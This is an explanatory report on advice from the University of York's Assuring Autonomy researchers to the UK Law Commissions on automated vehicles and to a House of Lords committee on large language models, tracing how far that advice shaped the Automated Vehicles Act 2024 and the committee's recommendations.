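# Evidence from York's Assuring Autonomy researchers to UK government consultations and parliamentary inquiries

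## Who at York advises the UK government and Parliament, and how does such advice work?

The University of York has a research group that studies how to show that robots, self-driving vehicles and other machines run by AI are safe enough to use. The group was called the Assuring Autonomy International Programme (AAIP) from 2018 to 2023 and is now the Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA). In the same years, the UK was writing its first full set of laws for self-driving vehicles and debating how to regulate AI in general. York researchers sent advice on the vehicles to the Law Commissions, the independent bodies that recommend changes to the law in England and Wales and in Scotland. York's best-known safety engineer gave evidence to Parliament on AI, and the group published guidance on AI for policymakers.

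### AAIP, CfAA and their director

According to the University of York's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme*, the programme (AAIP) was a £12 million initiative funded by the university and Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity that pays for research into engineering safety. The programme supported 26 demonstrator projects around the world, training for more than 1,000 people and 169 peer-reviewed papers.

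CfAA is a £10 million partnership between the same two organisations. The Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* gives a third figure, a grant of £13.9 million for 2017 to 2028. Those dates span both AAIP and CfAA, so the grant is probably the Foundation's share of the funding for both, not extra money.

John McDermid has directed both. He became professor of software engineering at York in 1987 and director of AAIP in 2018, according to the Live Science profile *John McDermid*, which also describes him as an adviser to the Ministry of Defence, Rolls-Royce and the self-driving company FiveAI.

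### What a safety case is

Assurance means justified confidence that a system has some property, such as safety. Engineers usually set out the justification in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. The nuclear and rail industries relied on safety cases long before anyone needed them for AI. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues argue that existing safety processes still apply to autonomous systems, but that engineers must add new methods to them, especially where machine learning handles perception or decision-making.

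An invented example shows the parts. Suppose a hospital wants to run a driverless shuttle between its car park and its main entrance.

The claim is that the shuttle is acceptably safe on that one route, in daylight, at no more than 15 miles per hour. The safety case does not cover running it faster or at night.

The argument breaks the claim into smaller ones that somebody can check. One of these concerns the danger of hitting a pedestrian. At 15 miles per hour, the shuttle covers 6.7 metres each second. If the software takes half a second to react, the shuttle travels 3.4 metres before it starts to brake. If the brakes then slow it by 4 metres per second every second, it travels another 5.6 metres before stopping (the speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration), for a total of 9 metres. The designers therefore require the cameras and software to detect a pedestrian from at least 15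 metres away, which leaves 6 metres to spare.

The evidence is a set of brake tests and a trial of the detector. If the detector encounters 3,000 pedestrians in the trial and misses none, its true miss rate could still be above zero. A standard statistical rule of thumb divides three by the number of pedestrians, which gives 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 1 in 1,000. The case also has to include an argument that this rate is low enough, which depends on how many people step in front of the shuttle in a year and on what else protects them.

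Safety engineers call a reason to doubt part of the argument a defeater. Somebody may notice that the 3,000 pedestrians included no wheelchair users, which is a serious gap outside a hospital. Ice may cut the deceleration to 1.5 metres per second squared, which raises the stopping distance to about 18 metres and makes the 15-metre requirement too short. The supplier may update the detector, so that the trial results describe software the shuttle no longer runs. Any of these would mean that nobody has shown the shuttle to be safe, although it may be.

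In a University of York statement released on 19 June 2019, McDermid said that vehicles which learn and receive software updates need "a dynamic assurance method", one that keeps pace with the system as it changes. A law that relies on safety cases has to settle who writes them, who checks them and how often, and who is responsible for a bad one.

### How advice reaches the state

Outside experts have four main ways to give UK lawmakers and officials their views on such questions. These routes differ considerably in who has to reply and how much the public can see.

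The Law Commission (2025) describes itself as a statutory body independent of government, set up under a 1965 Act and sponsored by the Ministry of Justice. It publishes consultation papers with numbered questions that anyone may answer. The Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission jointly reviewed self-driving vehicles at the government's request, and issued three consultation papers between 2018 and 2020.

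The Commissions do not have to reply to each respondent, but they publish a great deal. The first paper drew 178 responses and more than 2,600 pages of discussion. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2019) analyses the answers question by question. The Commissions warned that they had often taken only a few phrases from a response and had not quoted many arguments at all, so they put the full texts online.

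The government has a duty to reply to the Law Commission's final recommendations, though ministers are free to reject them. Under a protocol agreed in 2010, the minister responsible should give an interim answer within six months and a full one within a year. The Lord Chancellor must also report to Parliament every year on what has happened to the Commission's recommendations. The Ministry of Justice's *Report on the implementation of Law Commission recommendations* (2026) sorts them into those the government has implemented, is implementing or has yet to decide on.

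Government departments consult on their proposals and issue calls for evidence when they are still gathering facts. Under government guidance, a department should publish its response within 12 weeks or explain the delay, though no general law enforces this. The response is often a summary that doesn't name respondents. The UK government's *Automated vehicles statement of safety principles*, for instance, reports 45 answers to one question and attributes the views in them to "multiple respondents" or "several", so readers cannot tell whose arguments influenced the department. To read an original response, a reader has to find a copy posted by the respondent or request one under freedom of information law.

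Regulators such as the Civil Aviation Authority and the Health and Safety Executive write much of the detailed guidance that companies follow, and they consult on drafts. Each regulator's duties to consult and reply come from the laws that govern it, and publication practices vary. Regulators also respond to other bodies' consultations. The Health and Safety Executive and the Information Commissioner's Office both answered the third self-driving consultation, so an expert who persuades a regulator may also have their views passed on in the regulator's own response.

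**Select committee inquiries.** A select committee is a group of MPs or members of the House of Lords that investigates a subject and reports on it. Once a committee opens an inquiry, anyone may send written evidence, and the committee normally publishes the evidence it accepts, with the author's name. Only invited witnesses give oral evidence. Members question them, usually in public, and Parliament publishes a transcript.

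The committee does not reply to its witnesses either. It makes recommendations to the government, which can reject every one of them and by convention replies in writing within two months. The reply can take longer. The Lords committee that investigated large language models, the technology behind chatbots, reported in early February 2024, and the government responded on 2 May, according to the UK Parliament's *Large language models* page.

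### The confirmed submissions

Two written responses and one committee appearance are on the public record. The written responses are in the Law Commission's *Responses to the Automated Vehicles consultation 2018-19* and *Responses to Automated Vehicles consultation paper 3*, and the appearance is in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023).

| Date | Body and subject | Who gave the advice | Form | Is the text public? |
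|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation closed 18 February 2019 | Law Commissions, first consultation on automated vehicles | University of York, through Professor Arvind Thiruvallore Thattai | Written response AV169, one of 178 | Yes, the Law Commission published all responses |
| Consultation closed 18 March 2021 | Law Commissions, third consultation on automated vehicles | AAIP | Written response AVRF007, one of 117 | Yes, the Law Commission published all responses |
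| 8 November 2023 | House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, inquiry into large language models | John McDermid | Oral evidence | Yes, as a transcript |

These are the submissions that official pages confirm. York may have made others, especially to regulators.

AAIP's name is on only one of the three. Thattai submitted the 2019 response as the university's research lead for risk, evidence and decision-making. The response came out of a workshop with people from computer science, law, management, philosophy and sociology. A few months later, McDermid said that AAIP had "contributed to the consultation". It most likely did so through the workshop, since the computer scientists there came from the field of automated systems, but the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission mention neither AAIP nor McDermid in their description of the response. In 2023 the Lords committee listed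 McDermid as a York professor and as chairman of Rapita Systems, which makes tools for testing critical software, but did not mention AAIP in the listing.

York did not respond to some consultations, at least not under its own name. The Law Commission's *Responses to Automated Vehicles consultation paper 2* has 109 entries, none from York. The Commission received 23 responses to its 2025 consultation on traffic management for drones and other uncrewed aircraft. Its *Aviation autonomy* (2026) names 21 of the respondents, none of them York, and lists the other two as anonymous.

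Another response, the UKRI TAS Hub's *AI Regulation Proposals*, lists Beverley Townsend, a research associate at York, as a contributor. It is a joint response on behalf of a national research network on trustworthy autonomous systems. Townsend worked in the network's Resilience Node, a different programme from AAIP.

Much of what York has said about policy was never submitted to an official body as evidence. The June 2019 statement was a press reaction to the Law Commissions' announcement. The University of York's *Delivering a safe and inclusive AI future for the UK* is guidance that AAIP published around the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. In *Where next for the AI Opportunities Action Plan?*, McDermid suggested six improvements to a plan the government had already published. Officials may have read all three, but they did not have to log them, publish them or reply.

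### How to judge influence

York and its funder both say the work has changed policy. The University of York states that AAIP's demonstrator projects "influenced changes to regulation and policy", that the programme contributed to government white papers, and that the government's website still uses its projects as case studies. The university's summary does not name the policies or white papers. Lloyd's Register Foundation goes further, saying CfAA's experts "helped influence the international political landscape around AI". As examples, it says they reviewed a government paper on the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, and gave evidence to the Lords committee.

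Those are claims by the organisation that did the work and the one that paid for most of it. The Foundation's examples are also things that York people did. Whether any minister, commissioner or peer then decided something differently is another matter, and it takes other documents to find out. Three grades help to keep the possibilities apart:

- **Traceable uptake:** an official document names or quotes York in support of a decision.
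- **Shared view:** the decision matches what York recommended, but other people recommended it too.
- **No trace:** nothing on the record connects York's advice to a decision.

Evidence has traceable uptake only if a decision relies on it. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles Consultation Paper 3* (2022) includes AAIP in its list of abbreviations, which suggests that the Commissions discuss AAIP's response by name. That would prove that someone read the response, but not that a decision relied on it.

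When a consultation draws many responses, most successful advice will fall in the middle grade. In 2019 the Law Commissions reported "strong support" for a scheme to check the safety of automated driving systems, and McDermid welcomed it the same day. Most of the 178 respondents were in favour, so no one can tell what York's agreement added. The case for York's influence is stronger where York argued for something unusual, or argued for it first, and the decision followed.

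A submission given the lowest grade may still have had influence. The Commissions left many arguments unquoted, and departments often summarise responses without names, so a good submission can change an official's mind without the published record showing it. Advice also reaches government through other people. FiveAI, a company that McDermid advised and AAIP worked with, answered all three self-driving consultations. If the company and York made the same point, the Commissions may have heard one idea twice, and the published responses would make it look like two independent opinions.

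## What did York tell the Law Commissions about self-driving vehicles, and did the law follow?

York's most detailed advice on self-driving vehicles came in AAIP's response to the Law Commissions' third consultation, which closed in March 2021. AAIP wanted a self-driving car to be able to stop safely if the person inside ignores a request to take over. It argued that being safer than the average driver was not enough, and that regulators should approve the driving system and the vehicle together. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes close to AAIP's view on all three points. But many other respondents took the same view, and the Commissions had already proposed something similar on safe stopping and joint approval before AAIP responded.

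### The three consultations

The Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, a government unit, asked the Commissions to review the law. Their first paper, in November 2018, covered safety checks and who is liable when a car drives itself. In October 2019 they published another on passenger services such as driverless taxis. York did not respond to that paper under its own name.

The third paper, in December 2020, set out a complete legal scheme. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission published their analysis of the responses to it on 26 January 2022, alongside their final report. They named or quoted AAIP on about ten subjects, but warned that nothing in the analysis represented their decided views, so a quotation does not mean that they agreed.

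AAIP does not appear in the Commissions' chapters on investigating collisions, on the legal duties of the person in the driving seat, or on vehicles with nobody in that seat. It may still have answered those questions, since the Commissions quoted only part of what they received. In these areas Parliament largely did what the Commissions had proposed. The Act provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them, not to assign blame, and makes it a crime for a company to mislead the regulator about safety. Of the respondents who answered, 67 of 82 had backed an investigation unit and 49 of 73 the new offences.

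### McDermid's statement in 2019

In June 2019 the Law Commission announced the findings of the first consultation. The Commissions suggested that the national safety scheme respondents had backed might have to cover driver training, software updates, roadworthiness and data, as well as the vehicle's initial safety. They encouraged the government to consider a forum where developers and regulators could work out how road rules apply to software.

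McDermid welcomed all of this. He called for assurance that keeps up with software changes, agreed that safety depends on more than the vehicle, and offered AAIP's work with FiveAI as an example of the collaboration that road rules would need. The announcement had already covered all of these subjects. His statement is good evidence of what he thought, but it can't have caused findings that the Commissions had already published. It also leaves out what AAIP had argued in the consultation.

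McDermid was most specific about training. He pointed out that the UK driving test examines how well somebody controls a vehicle, not how well they take over from a machine in an emergency. He described the person taking over as "monitoring in case of emergencies". This differs somewhat from the Commissions' "user-in-charge", who sits in the driving seat while the system drives and does not have to monitor anything. In the 2018 proposal, this person would take over only "in planned circumstances or after the vehicle has come to a stop".

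The difference matters because people are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely needs intervention. The Urban Transport Group, which represents city transport authorities, told the Commissions in 2021 that a user with nothing to do would quickly become bored, drowsy or distracted. Training might help users take over well when the car alerts them, but it is much less likely to keep them attentive during two hours on a motorway without an alert.

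### Does the car have to stop safely by itself?

By the third consultation, the Commissions had worked out the handover in more detail. The user-in-charge may read or watch a film while the car drives. When the system reaches a situation it can't handle, it issues a transition demand by stopping any film and using lights, sound and vibration to signal that the user must take over within a set time.

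The Commissions thought that users should get at least 10 seconds, but did not feel able to set a minimum. A car at 70 miles per hour covers 313 metres in that time, while the user has to put down whatever they are doing, look around and work out what is wrong. AAIP was one of 28 respondents who raised concerns about the time allowed. DAC Beachcroft, a law firm that works for insurers, doubted that anyone could regain awareness of the road in 10 seconds unless they had been partly watching it. FiveAI asked for more research to set a benchmark, and wanted any minimum put in guidance so that regulators could change it easily.

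A user may also fail to respond at all, perhaps because they are asleep or ill. Engineers use "minimal risk condition" to mean a safe stopped state that the vehicle reaches without help. The obvious rule would be to count a car as self-driving only if it can reach this state.

In their third paper the Commissions rejected that rule. They thought a minimal risk condition was too hard to define, because experts disagreed on what counts as a safe stop on a motorway. They preferred to judge the vehicle as a whole, by how often it issues transition demands, how often users don't respond, and what happens when they don't.

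As a hypothetical example, suppose a car issues one transition demand every 20 hours, users miss one in 500, and the car then stops in its lane. If one in 100 of those stops leads to a crash, missed demands cause one crash in every million hours of driving (20 × 500 × 100). A regulator might accept that rate, but a rule requiring the car to get out of live traffic would exclude it whatever its crash rate.

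A majority of respondents accepted the Commissions' approach, but a substantial minority did not. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission list AAIP among those who wanted a car to be able to stop at least outside an active lane of traffic before it could count as self-driving. The group's main arguments were these:

- **Danger:** Mobileye, which makes self-driving technology, argued that a car which depends on a human response puts people at risk whenever the response doesn't come. BLM Law did not accept that gradually stopping in lane was good enough. The RAC Foundation suggested that a car on a motorway might have to drive itself to the next exit or service area.
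- **Clear categories:** The car industry distinguishes Level 3 systems, which rely on a person to take over when asked, from Level 4 systems, which can reach a minimal risk condition alone. Psychologists at Cardiff University warned that blurring the two would confuse manufacturers and users about who is responsible. The insurer AXA feared that people would overestimate what Level 3 cars can do.

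Another problem with judging the vehicle as a whole is that it requires figures that are hard to get in advance. HORIBA MIRA, an engineering company, pointed out that nobody has ever been able to compare the accident rate of a new form of transport with that of the old one before putting it into wide use. Presumably nobody can know beforehand how often bored users will miss an alarm, either. A requirement to stop safely is easier to check in advance because engineers can test it on a track.

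The law has moved part of the way towards the minority's position. In January 2022 the Commissions defined a transition demand so that, if nobody responds, the system "performs a risk mitigation manoeuvre bringing it to a stop". Their third paper had already assumed that the car would stop somehow, so this was probably not a concession. The 2024 Act is firmer, because it lets ministers authorise a car that issues transition demands only if the car can deal safely with a user who fails to take over. The Act does not require the car to leave a live lane, so ministers and regulators are left to decide whether stopping in lane is safe enough.

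It is unclear how much of this is due to York. The Commissions name 15 respondents who wanted a safe stop, including cycling campaigners, insurers, lawyers and Transport for London. AAIP appears only in the footnote that lists them, and the arguments the Commissions quote come from others. The footnote also groups together respondents who disagreed, since it includes FiveAI, although the Commissions report elsewhere that FiveAI would have accepted a slow stop in lane.

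The idea of a safe stop was also not new in 2021. The user-in-charge in the 2018 proposal would have taken over from a Level 4 system, which can stop safely without help. Respondents who asked for a safe stop in 2021 were partly asking the Commissions to return to their original position. The law matches York's view on this point, but York's contribution can't be separated from that of the other 14 respondents.

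### How safe is safe enough?

The Commissions asked which of three standards an automated vehicle should meet. None won a majority among the 89 respondents.

| Standard | Respondents in favour |
|---|---|
| As safe as a competent and careful human driver | 22 |
| As safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault | 5 |
| Safer, overall, than the average human driver | 24 |
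| None of these | 38 |

The average is a lower standard than it sounds, because it includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. The insurer Direct Line cited a figure attributing 94% of serious crashes to human error. If that figure is right, a driver who never made such errors would have about one-seventeenth as many serious crashes as the average. But the Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders, the industry's trade body, preferred the lower standard, arguing that setting it too high at first would delay the technology and lead to more deaths in the meantime.

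AAIP thought being safer than the average driver was not an acceptable measure and supported a "blend of measures". FiveAI called blending impracticable and asked what a regulator should do with a vehicle that passes one test and fails another. York had presented FiveAI as a partner in 2019, but the two clearly did not coordinate their answers on this point.

The Commissions' final report left the choice of standard to ministers, but Parliament then set a minimum in the Act. Ministers must publish a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that their use makes roads in Great Britain safer overall. By including both aims, the Act deals with FiveAI's objection.

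The law rejected the average driver standard, as AAIP had wanted, even though that option had slightly more support than any other single standard. AAIP was far from alone in wanting a higher standard. Twenty-two respondents chose the careful and competent driver, and several of those who rejected all three options thought even that was too low. The Faculty of Advocates, the professional body for Scottish barristers, came closest to the Act's mechanism. It suggested that the law should require the Secretary of State to define and publish the standard, because a single sentence in an Act could not capture it.

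An average can also hide unequal risks. BLM Law warned that automated vehicles might make roads safer overall but more dangerous for pedestrians or cyclists. To address this kind of unfairness, AAIP proposed that vehicle regulators work with the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces discrimination law. Together they would identify where indirect discrimination could arise at each stage of developing and using a vehicle, write guidance for manufacturers, and build equality assessments into the safety case.

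AAIP stressed that this was "not just a dataset issue". A detector may miss wheelchair users because its training images included too few of them, but the problem could equally come from a test track with no dropped kerbs or from a company's choice of which streets to serve. The Commissions quoted the proposal at length, but the Act does not set up the partnership, and the analysis does not connect the proposal to any later decision.

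### Approving and testing the vehicle

In the third paper the Commissions suggested that a software developer could seek national approval for a driving system without being responsible for the whole vehicle. Only 33 of the 74 respondents agreed outright. AAIP objected that a driving system and a vehicle that each passed separately may not be safe together, so every model fitted with the system would need its own approval. Brakes, steering, suspension and sensor position all affect how well the system drives, and the type of paint can too if the radar sits behind it.

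A simple calculation supports AAIP's case. At 30 miles per hour, a vehicle that slows by 8 metres per second every second stops in about 11 metres. A heavier one that slows by only 5 metres per second every second takes about 18 metres. If the same software starts braking 15 metres from a pedestrian in both vehicles, the first stops in time and the second hits the pedestrian.

The Act follows this logic, since ministers authorise vehicles, not free-standing software. But the Commissions' own scheme already had a later stage at which the company would submit the whole vehicle, and carmakers, insurers and FiveAI raised much the same objection as AAIP. In summarising the complaints, the Commissions wrote that "installed" was the wrong word because a driving system must be integrated when the vehicle is made. AAIP had said something similar, but the Commissions' wording is nearly identical to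 that of the Association of British Insurers and Thatcham Research, the insurers' vehicle research centre.

AAIP's most unusual advice was that the regulator "should not carry out the tests" on self-driving vehicles. It said regulators, or experts working for them, should watch other people's tests instead. The Commissions had proposed that manufacturers should submit a safety case, and that the regulator should audit it and carry out at least some tests of its own. Of 73 respondents, 56 agreed with the whole proposal. AAIP did support safety cases, and wanted manufacturers to justify specifically how they had reduced each risk as far as was reasonably practicable.

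It gave two reasons: regulators usually lack the resources to test well, and a test shows only what the vehicle did, not why. A car that stops for a dummy pedestrian on a test track may have recognised a human shape, or it may have learned to react to the metal stand holding the dummy up. The test result would be the same in both cases, but the car's behaviour on a real street would be very different. Somebody who has examined the design and the training data has a better chance of noticing the problem.

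A weakness of this argument is that a regulator that only watches depends heavily on the people it regulates. Transport for London wanted the regulator to test vehicles extensively, on real roads and in simulation. The Faculty of Advocates wanted testers independent of the regulator to challenge manufacturers' claims, partly to stop the regulator getting too close to the industry. It cited the diesel emissions scandal, in which manufacturers concentrated on passing the test instead of real performance. That example supports both sides, because it shows the limits of testing as well as the danger of trusting manufacturers.

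The Act leaves most of the procedure for authorising vehicles to later regulations. A decision to have regulators witness tests but not run them would be better evidence of York's influence than anything in the Act so far, because AAIP was almost alone in favouring this approach.

### Keeping vehicles safe in use

None of the 65 respondents opposed a scheme to monitor vehicles after approval; 57 said yes and the rest made other comments. AAIP mainly pointed out difficulties. Along with the developer Oxbotica, it said the regulator would have to hire and keep experts in machine learning. AAIP also wanted the regulator to keep reviewing its data and methods for comparing automated vehicles with ordinary ones.

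The comparison relies on lagging measures, which count actual harm such as injuries, and leading measures, which count bad driving that could have caused harm, such as near misses. Leading measures give a warning sooner, but AAIP and the Institute of Highway Engineers noted that they are hard to collect. They are also hard to interpret. FiveAI pointed out that frequent hard braking suggests a bad human driver, but an automated car may brake hard because other drivers have learned that they can cut in front of it.

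Even collisions may go unrecorded. A United Nations expert group on AI for driving described the "Molly problem", in which an empty automated car hits a girl who is crossing the road alone, and nobody witnesses it. The group found no regulations or agreed standards that would require the car to detect the collision or save the data.

The Act now requires ministers to monitor how authorised vehicles perform. No respondent to the consultation opposed monitoring, so there is no reason to credit any one of them for this requirement.

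AAIP's advice on training in 2021 differed in emphasis from McDermid's statement in 2019. He had seen "a clear need for additional training", whereas AAIP said that manufacturers should ideally make vehicles so intuitive that people could use them safely without training. It was thinking of hire cars, whose drivers may never have used the model before and are unlikely to take a course first. The two views are compatible, since users may need training until the designs improve. AAIP also concluded that legislation and mandatory standards might be necessary to stop controls varying too much between vehicles, but the Act does not standardise them.

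### What the government has still to decide

The Act is a framework, and the Department for Transport has been consulting on the details. It called for evidence on the statement of safety principles in 2025 and opened a further consultation on the principles in June 2026. A separate call for evidence on the rest of the regulatory framework closed in March 2026.

No public source confirms that CfAA answered any of these consultations. The government's summary of views on the safety principles is anonymous, so it does not show whether CfAA responded. York's influence is therefore harder to trace at this stage than during the Law Commissions' review, although the consultations cover much of what AAIP wrote about in 2021, including how to measure safety and what evidence a manufacturer must provide.

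## What did York researchers tell parliamentary committees about AI?

John McDermid told a House of Lords committee in November 2023 that testing a large language model before release is not enough to show that it is safe. He wanted regulators to judge each use of a model separately. He also recommended safety cases and a duty on developers to help when something goes wrong. The committee took up his suggestion that the Law Commission review who is liable when a model causes harm, but its report did not mention safety cases.

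### The witnesses and their interests

The Communications and Digital Committee held the session mainly to hear about open and closed models. The developer of an open model publishes at least some of its parts, such as its code, training data or weights (the numbers it learns during training). Other people can then examine the model and often alter it. The developer of a closed model keeps most of this private and controls who can use it.

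Three other witnesses appeared with McDermid. Moez Draief was managing director of Mozilla.ai, an AI company from the organisation behind the Firefox browser. Irene Solaiman was head of global policy at Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Adriano Koshiyama was co-chief executive of Holistic AI, which audits AI systems.

Baroness Harding asked whether the arguments for open and closed models were both just commercial self-interest. The question was fair for this panel because Mozilla.ai and Hugging Face promote open models and Holistic AI sells audits. McDermid introduced himself as AAIP's director, and the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, addressed him as "an outsider" to the tech world. But he also had a commercial interest, as chairman of Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools. His evidence did little to promote those tools, because much of it was about what testing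 can't do.

### What regulators need to see

Draief argued that open models let many people look for problems and fix them. He did not want a few engineers in one part of the world to define safety for everyone.

As a counterexample, Koshiyama said that researchers had repeatedly found racial, gender and age bias in free facial recognition models, yet nobody had fixed the models and people were still using them. He said the case for closed software was that a company could pay an outside tester and accept liability if something went wrong.

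McDermid took neither side, saying regulators had "no choice but to deal with both". He said openness achieves little if a model is too complex to understand. He would learn nothing from looking at 2 billion weights, he said, and would rather know what the training data contain and whether they match the setting where people will use the model.

His own example was a model that recommends treatment for sepsis in adults and may give bad advice on a children's ward. If, say, 98% of the patients in the training data were adults, the hospital could see the risk from a simple table of ages but not from a file of weights. The developer of a closed model could supply that table without publishing anything else.

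Solaiman answered that language models are still being researched, so researchers need access to improve them. She said some feared they could not do their work even through the basic query services that companies offer, and many could not afford the computing power to run a large open model. This is a good reason not to rely entirely on McDermid's approach. Even if weights are useless to a regulator, they may help researchers find out what the regulator should ask for.

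For closed models, McDermid suggested a "requirement to collaborate" in dealing with problems, an idea from the Law Commission's work on self-driving vehicles. He did not explain how it would work. Presumably, if a hospital found that a model was recommending the wrong doses, the developer would have to help find the cause, because nobody outside the company could.

He thought open models would need the same requirement, but it is less clear who would have to meet it once thousands of people have copied and altered a model. Koshiyama's facial recognition models had well-known faults that apparently nobody was responsible for correcting.

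### The limits of testing

Lord Hall asked whether some models should have to pass safety tests before release. None of the witnesses opposed testing, but Draief warned that an expensive process would leave the market to the few companies that could afford it.

McDermid was more optimistic about competition. He compared independent testing to the NCAP crash ratings for cars, which manufacturers try hard to improve. One weakness of the comparison is that NCAP can put every car through the same crash, while Koshiyama said that each use of a language model needs different tests. Solaiman said that even popular tests for bias capture only part of the problem. One of these tests treats gender as having only two categories.

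McDermid called testing before deployment "necessary but far from sufficient". A language model can behave in so many ways that testers can try only a tiny fraction of them. Some behaviour also appears only once a system is in use, so he wanted regulators to keep watching after release. He gave the example of Cruise, a driverless taxi company that had just lost its licences in California.

Test results can also hide the failures that matter most, because developers usually train models to do well on average. McDermid pointed out that a self-driving car has to be much better at detecting close obstacles than distant ones. Suppose a detector misses 10 of 1,000 obstacles, which gives it an average score of 99%. If 100 of the obstacles were close and all 10 misses were among them, it missed 10% of the close obstacles. Someone therefore has to decide what the car needs before choosing the right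 test.

He was especially worried about hallucinations, which are false statements that a model produces as if they were true. People are more likely to act on an error if it sounds plausible. Koshiyama said testers could catch some of these errors, for example by comparing a model's summary with the original document. To catch an invented court case, they would need a database of all the real ones.

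### What AI could learn from aircraft

Lord Foster asked whether AI was too different from other complex technology for older industries to offer any lessons. McDermid thought they offered many, and gave safety cases as his first example. He said safety cases arose from serious accidents such as the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, and that researchers were already working on how to apply safety cases to AI.

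Engineers can start a safety case early, which is one advantage it has over a final test. McDermid said most of the unsafe systems he had seen "were bad from the concept stage". The developers had built what they intended, but it was a poor idea. Aerospace companies now have a standard for reviewing a concept before they develop it. They ask whether the idea is safe, whether existing technology can deliver it, and whether anyone knows how to assess the result.

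Aircraft designers also avoid relying on any single part. They install several systems that do the same job, preferably in different ways, and compare the results. If two systems each fail once in 100 times and their failures are unrelated, both will fail only once in 10,000. McDermid thought this approach was possible in AI but said few people had explored it. However, two language models trained on much the same web pages may make the same mistakes, in which case their agreement proves little.

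When a system fails, engineers need to find out why. McDermid had examined a computer failure that shut down UK air traffic control in 2014. The designers found the bug in 45 minutes because they had written the software so that they could analyse it. If they had simply switched it back on, it would have failed again in the same way. He said nobody knew how to find the cause of a failure in a language model, and that this should be a research priority.

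He also wanted AI companies to learn from mistakes as aviation does, by looking for causes instead of someone to blame and by keeping databases where people can report problems. This depends on staff feeling able to speak up. McDermid cited the Boeing 737 MAX as a case where staff did not, and said auditors should examine a company's culture as well as its products.

### When to regulate, and who is liable

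Baroness Harding asked when a government should start to regulate a new industry. McDermid said it depends on whether people can detect the harm and put it right. He said regulators can let a company release a product and then monitor it if the company can quickly spot mistakes and pay compensation, but should approve a system first if a mistake could kill the passengers on an aircraft. He recommended the Law Commission's report on self-driving vehicles as a model for systems that could physically harm people.

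This rule is easier to apply to a particular use of a model than to the model itself. One customer might use a language model to write advertisements while another uses the same model to advise nurses, and only the second use needs strict approval. McDermid therefore relied heavily on existing regulators, who know their own industries, but he said they would struggle for resources and skills and would need the government's help.

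McDermid's starting point on liability was that the manufacturer should pay, because AI systems are too complex for users to be held responsible. In aviation, a manufacturer is liable for a design flaw and an airline for poor maintenance. But an AI company's customer may retrain the model, and after an accident even an expert may be unable to tell whose work caused it. McDermid suggested that the Law Commission might look at such questions. Koshiyama thought insurance could cover some of the remaining risk.

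McDermid wanted the UK to act without waiting for other countries. He said international bodies for fields such as aviation and shipping "move very slowly", and he doubted that international consensus would produce good answers. Draief also supported UK action, arguing that building and testing models take the same skills, so a country that does neither will not be able to adapt or check the technology.

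### What the committee took up

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee heard 41 expert witnesses and received more than 900 pages of written evidence for its report *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). McDermid gave only oral evidence and is the only York entry in the witness list, but the report cites him on several subjects.

| McDermid's advice | Does the report cite him on it? | Closest recommendation |
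|---|---|---|
| Ask the Law Commission about liability | Yes | The Law Commission should review liability from developers to users, including for open models |
| Do not wait for international agreement | Yes | International work must not delay action in the UK |
| Research how to diagnose faults in models | Yes | The AI Safety Institute, a government body, should assess how catastrophes could arise and encourage designs that are safe from the start |
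| Give regulators more resources and skills | No | The government should resource regulators properly and give the main ones standard powers to obtain information and conduct audits |
| Do not rely on testing alone | No | The government should develop mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models |
| Require developers to collaborate | No | No general duty, but powers to make developers follow safety recommendations and to recall dangerous models |
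| Use safety cases | No | None |

The liability review is the clearest case of York's evidence affecting the report. The committee attributed the idea of involving the Law Commission only to McDermid, and made the recommendation three paragraphs later. He had said that "maybe" the Law Commission should look at the subject, but the committee went further and asked for a review of the whole supply chain. This is evidence that the committee took up his suggestion, but not that the government did.

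The case is weaker for the other two subjects on which the committee cited McDermid. Google DeepMind, the Alan Turing Institute and several industry groups also wanted the UK to follow its own path. The call for designs that are safe from the start is close to McDermid's view of bad concepts, but it is even closer to the evidence of Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist. He told the committee that developers were trying to make AI systems safe when they should be trying to make safe AI systems.

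The committee also made McDermid sound keener on international co-operation than he had been. It wrote that he thought more co-ordination would be valuable and saw aviation as proof that countries can co-ordinate on safe software. In the transcript, though, he mentioned international aviation rules as an example of slowness.

His warning about regulators proved right, although the committee based its recommendation on letters from the regulators themselves. The Equality and Human Rights Commission had no data scientists or AI governance specialists. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency had two data scientists and the equivalent of one and a half governance specialists, while Ofcom, the communications regulator, had 60 data scientists and machine learning experts. AAIP had proposed in 2021 that vehicle regulators work with the Equality and Human Rights Commission to prevent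 discrimination, but without these specialists the commission would have had little technical help to offer.

The committee differed most from McDermid on testing. It wanted the AI Safety Institute to set tests for the most powerful models, whereas he wanted regulators to examine how people would use a model in a particular setting. A test of the model could show that it helps people build weapons, which hospital and transport regulators are unlikely to look for. But it would not show whether the model's advice is safe on a children's ward, so the committee's tests alone would not give regulators most of what McDermid asked for.

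### The government's reply

The government agreed with much of the committee's outlook. Donelan (2024), then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, accepted that large language models would change the world about as much as the internet had. Stowell (2024) welcomed the government's agreement on the stakes, the likely trends and the overall approach.

The government's reply on liability was narrower than the committee's request for a Law Commission review of the whole supply chain. According to Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, the government said it had engaged legal experts to review liability for harms from highly capable general-purpose models. A Law Commission review would normally have included a public consultation. The government had also promised to report by the end of 2024 on new responsibilities for the developers of such models, but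 it lost the general election in July.

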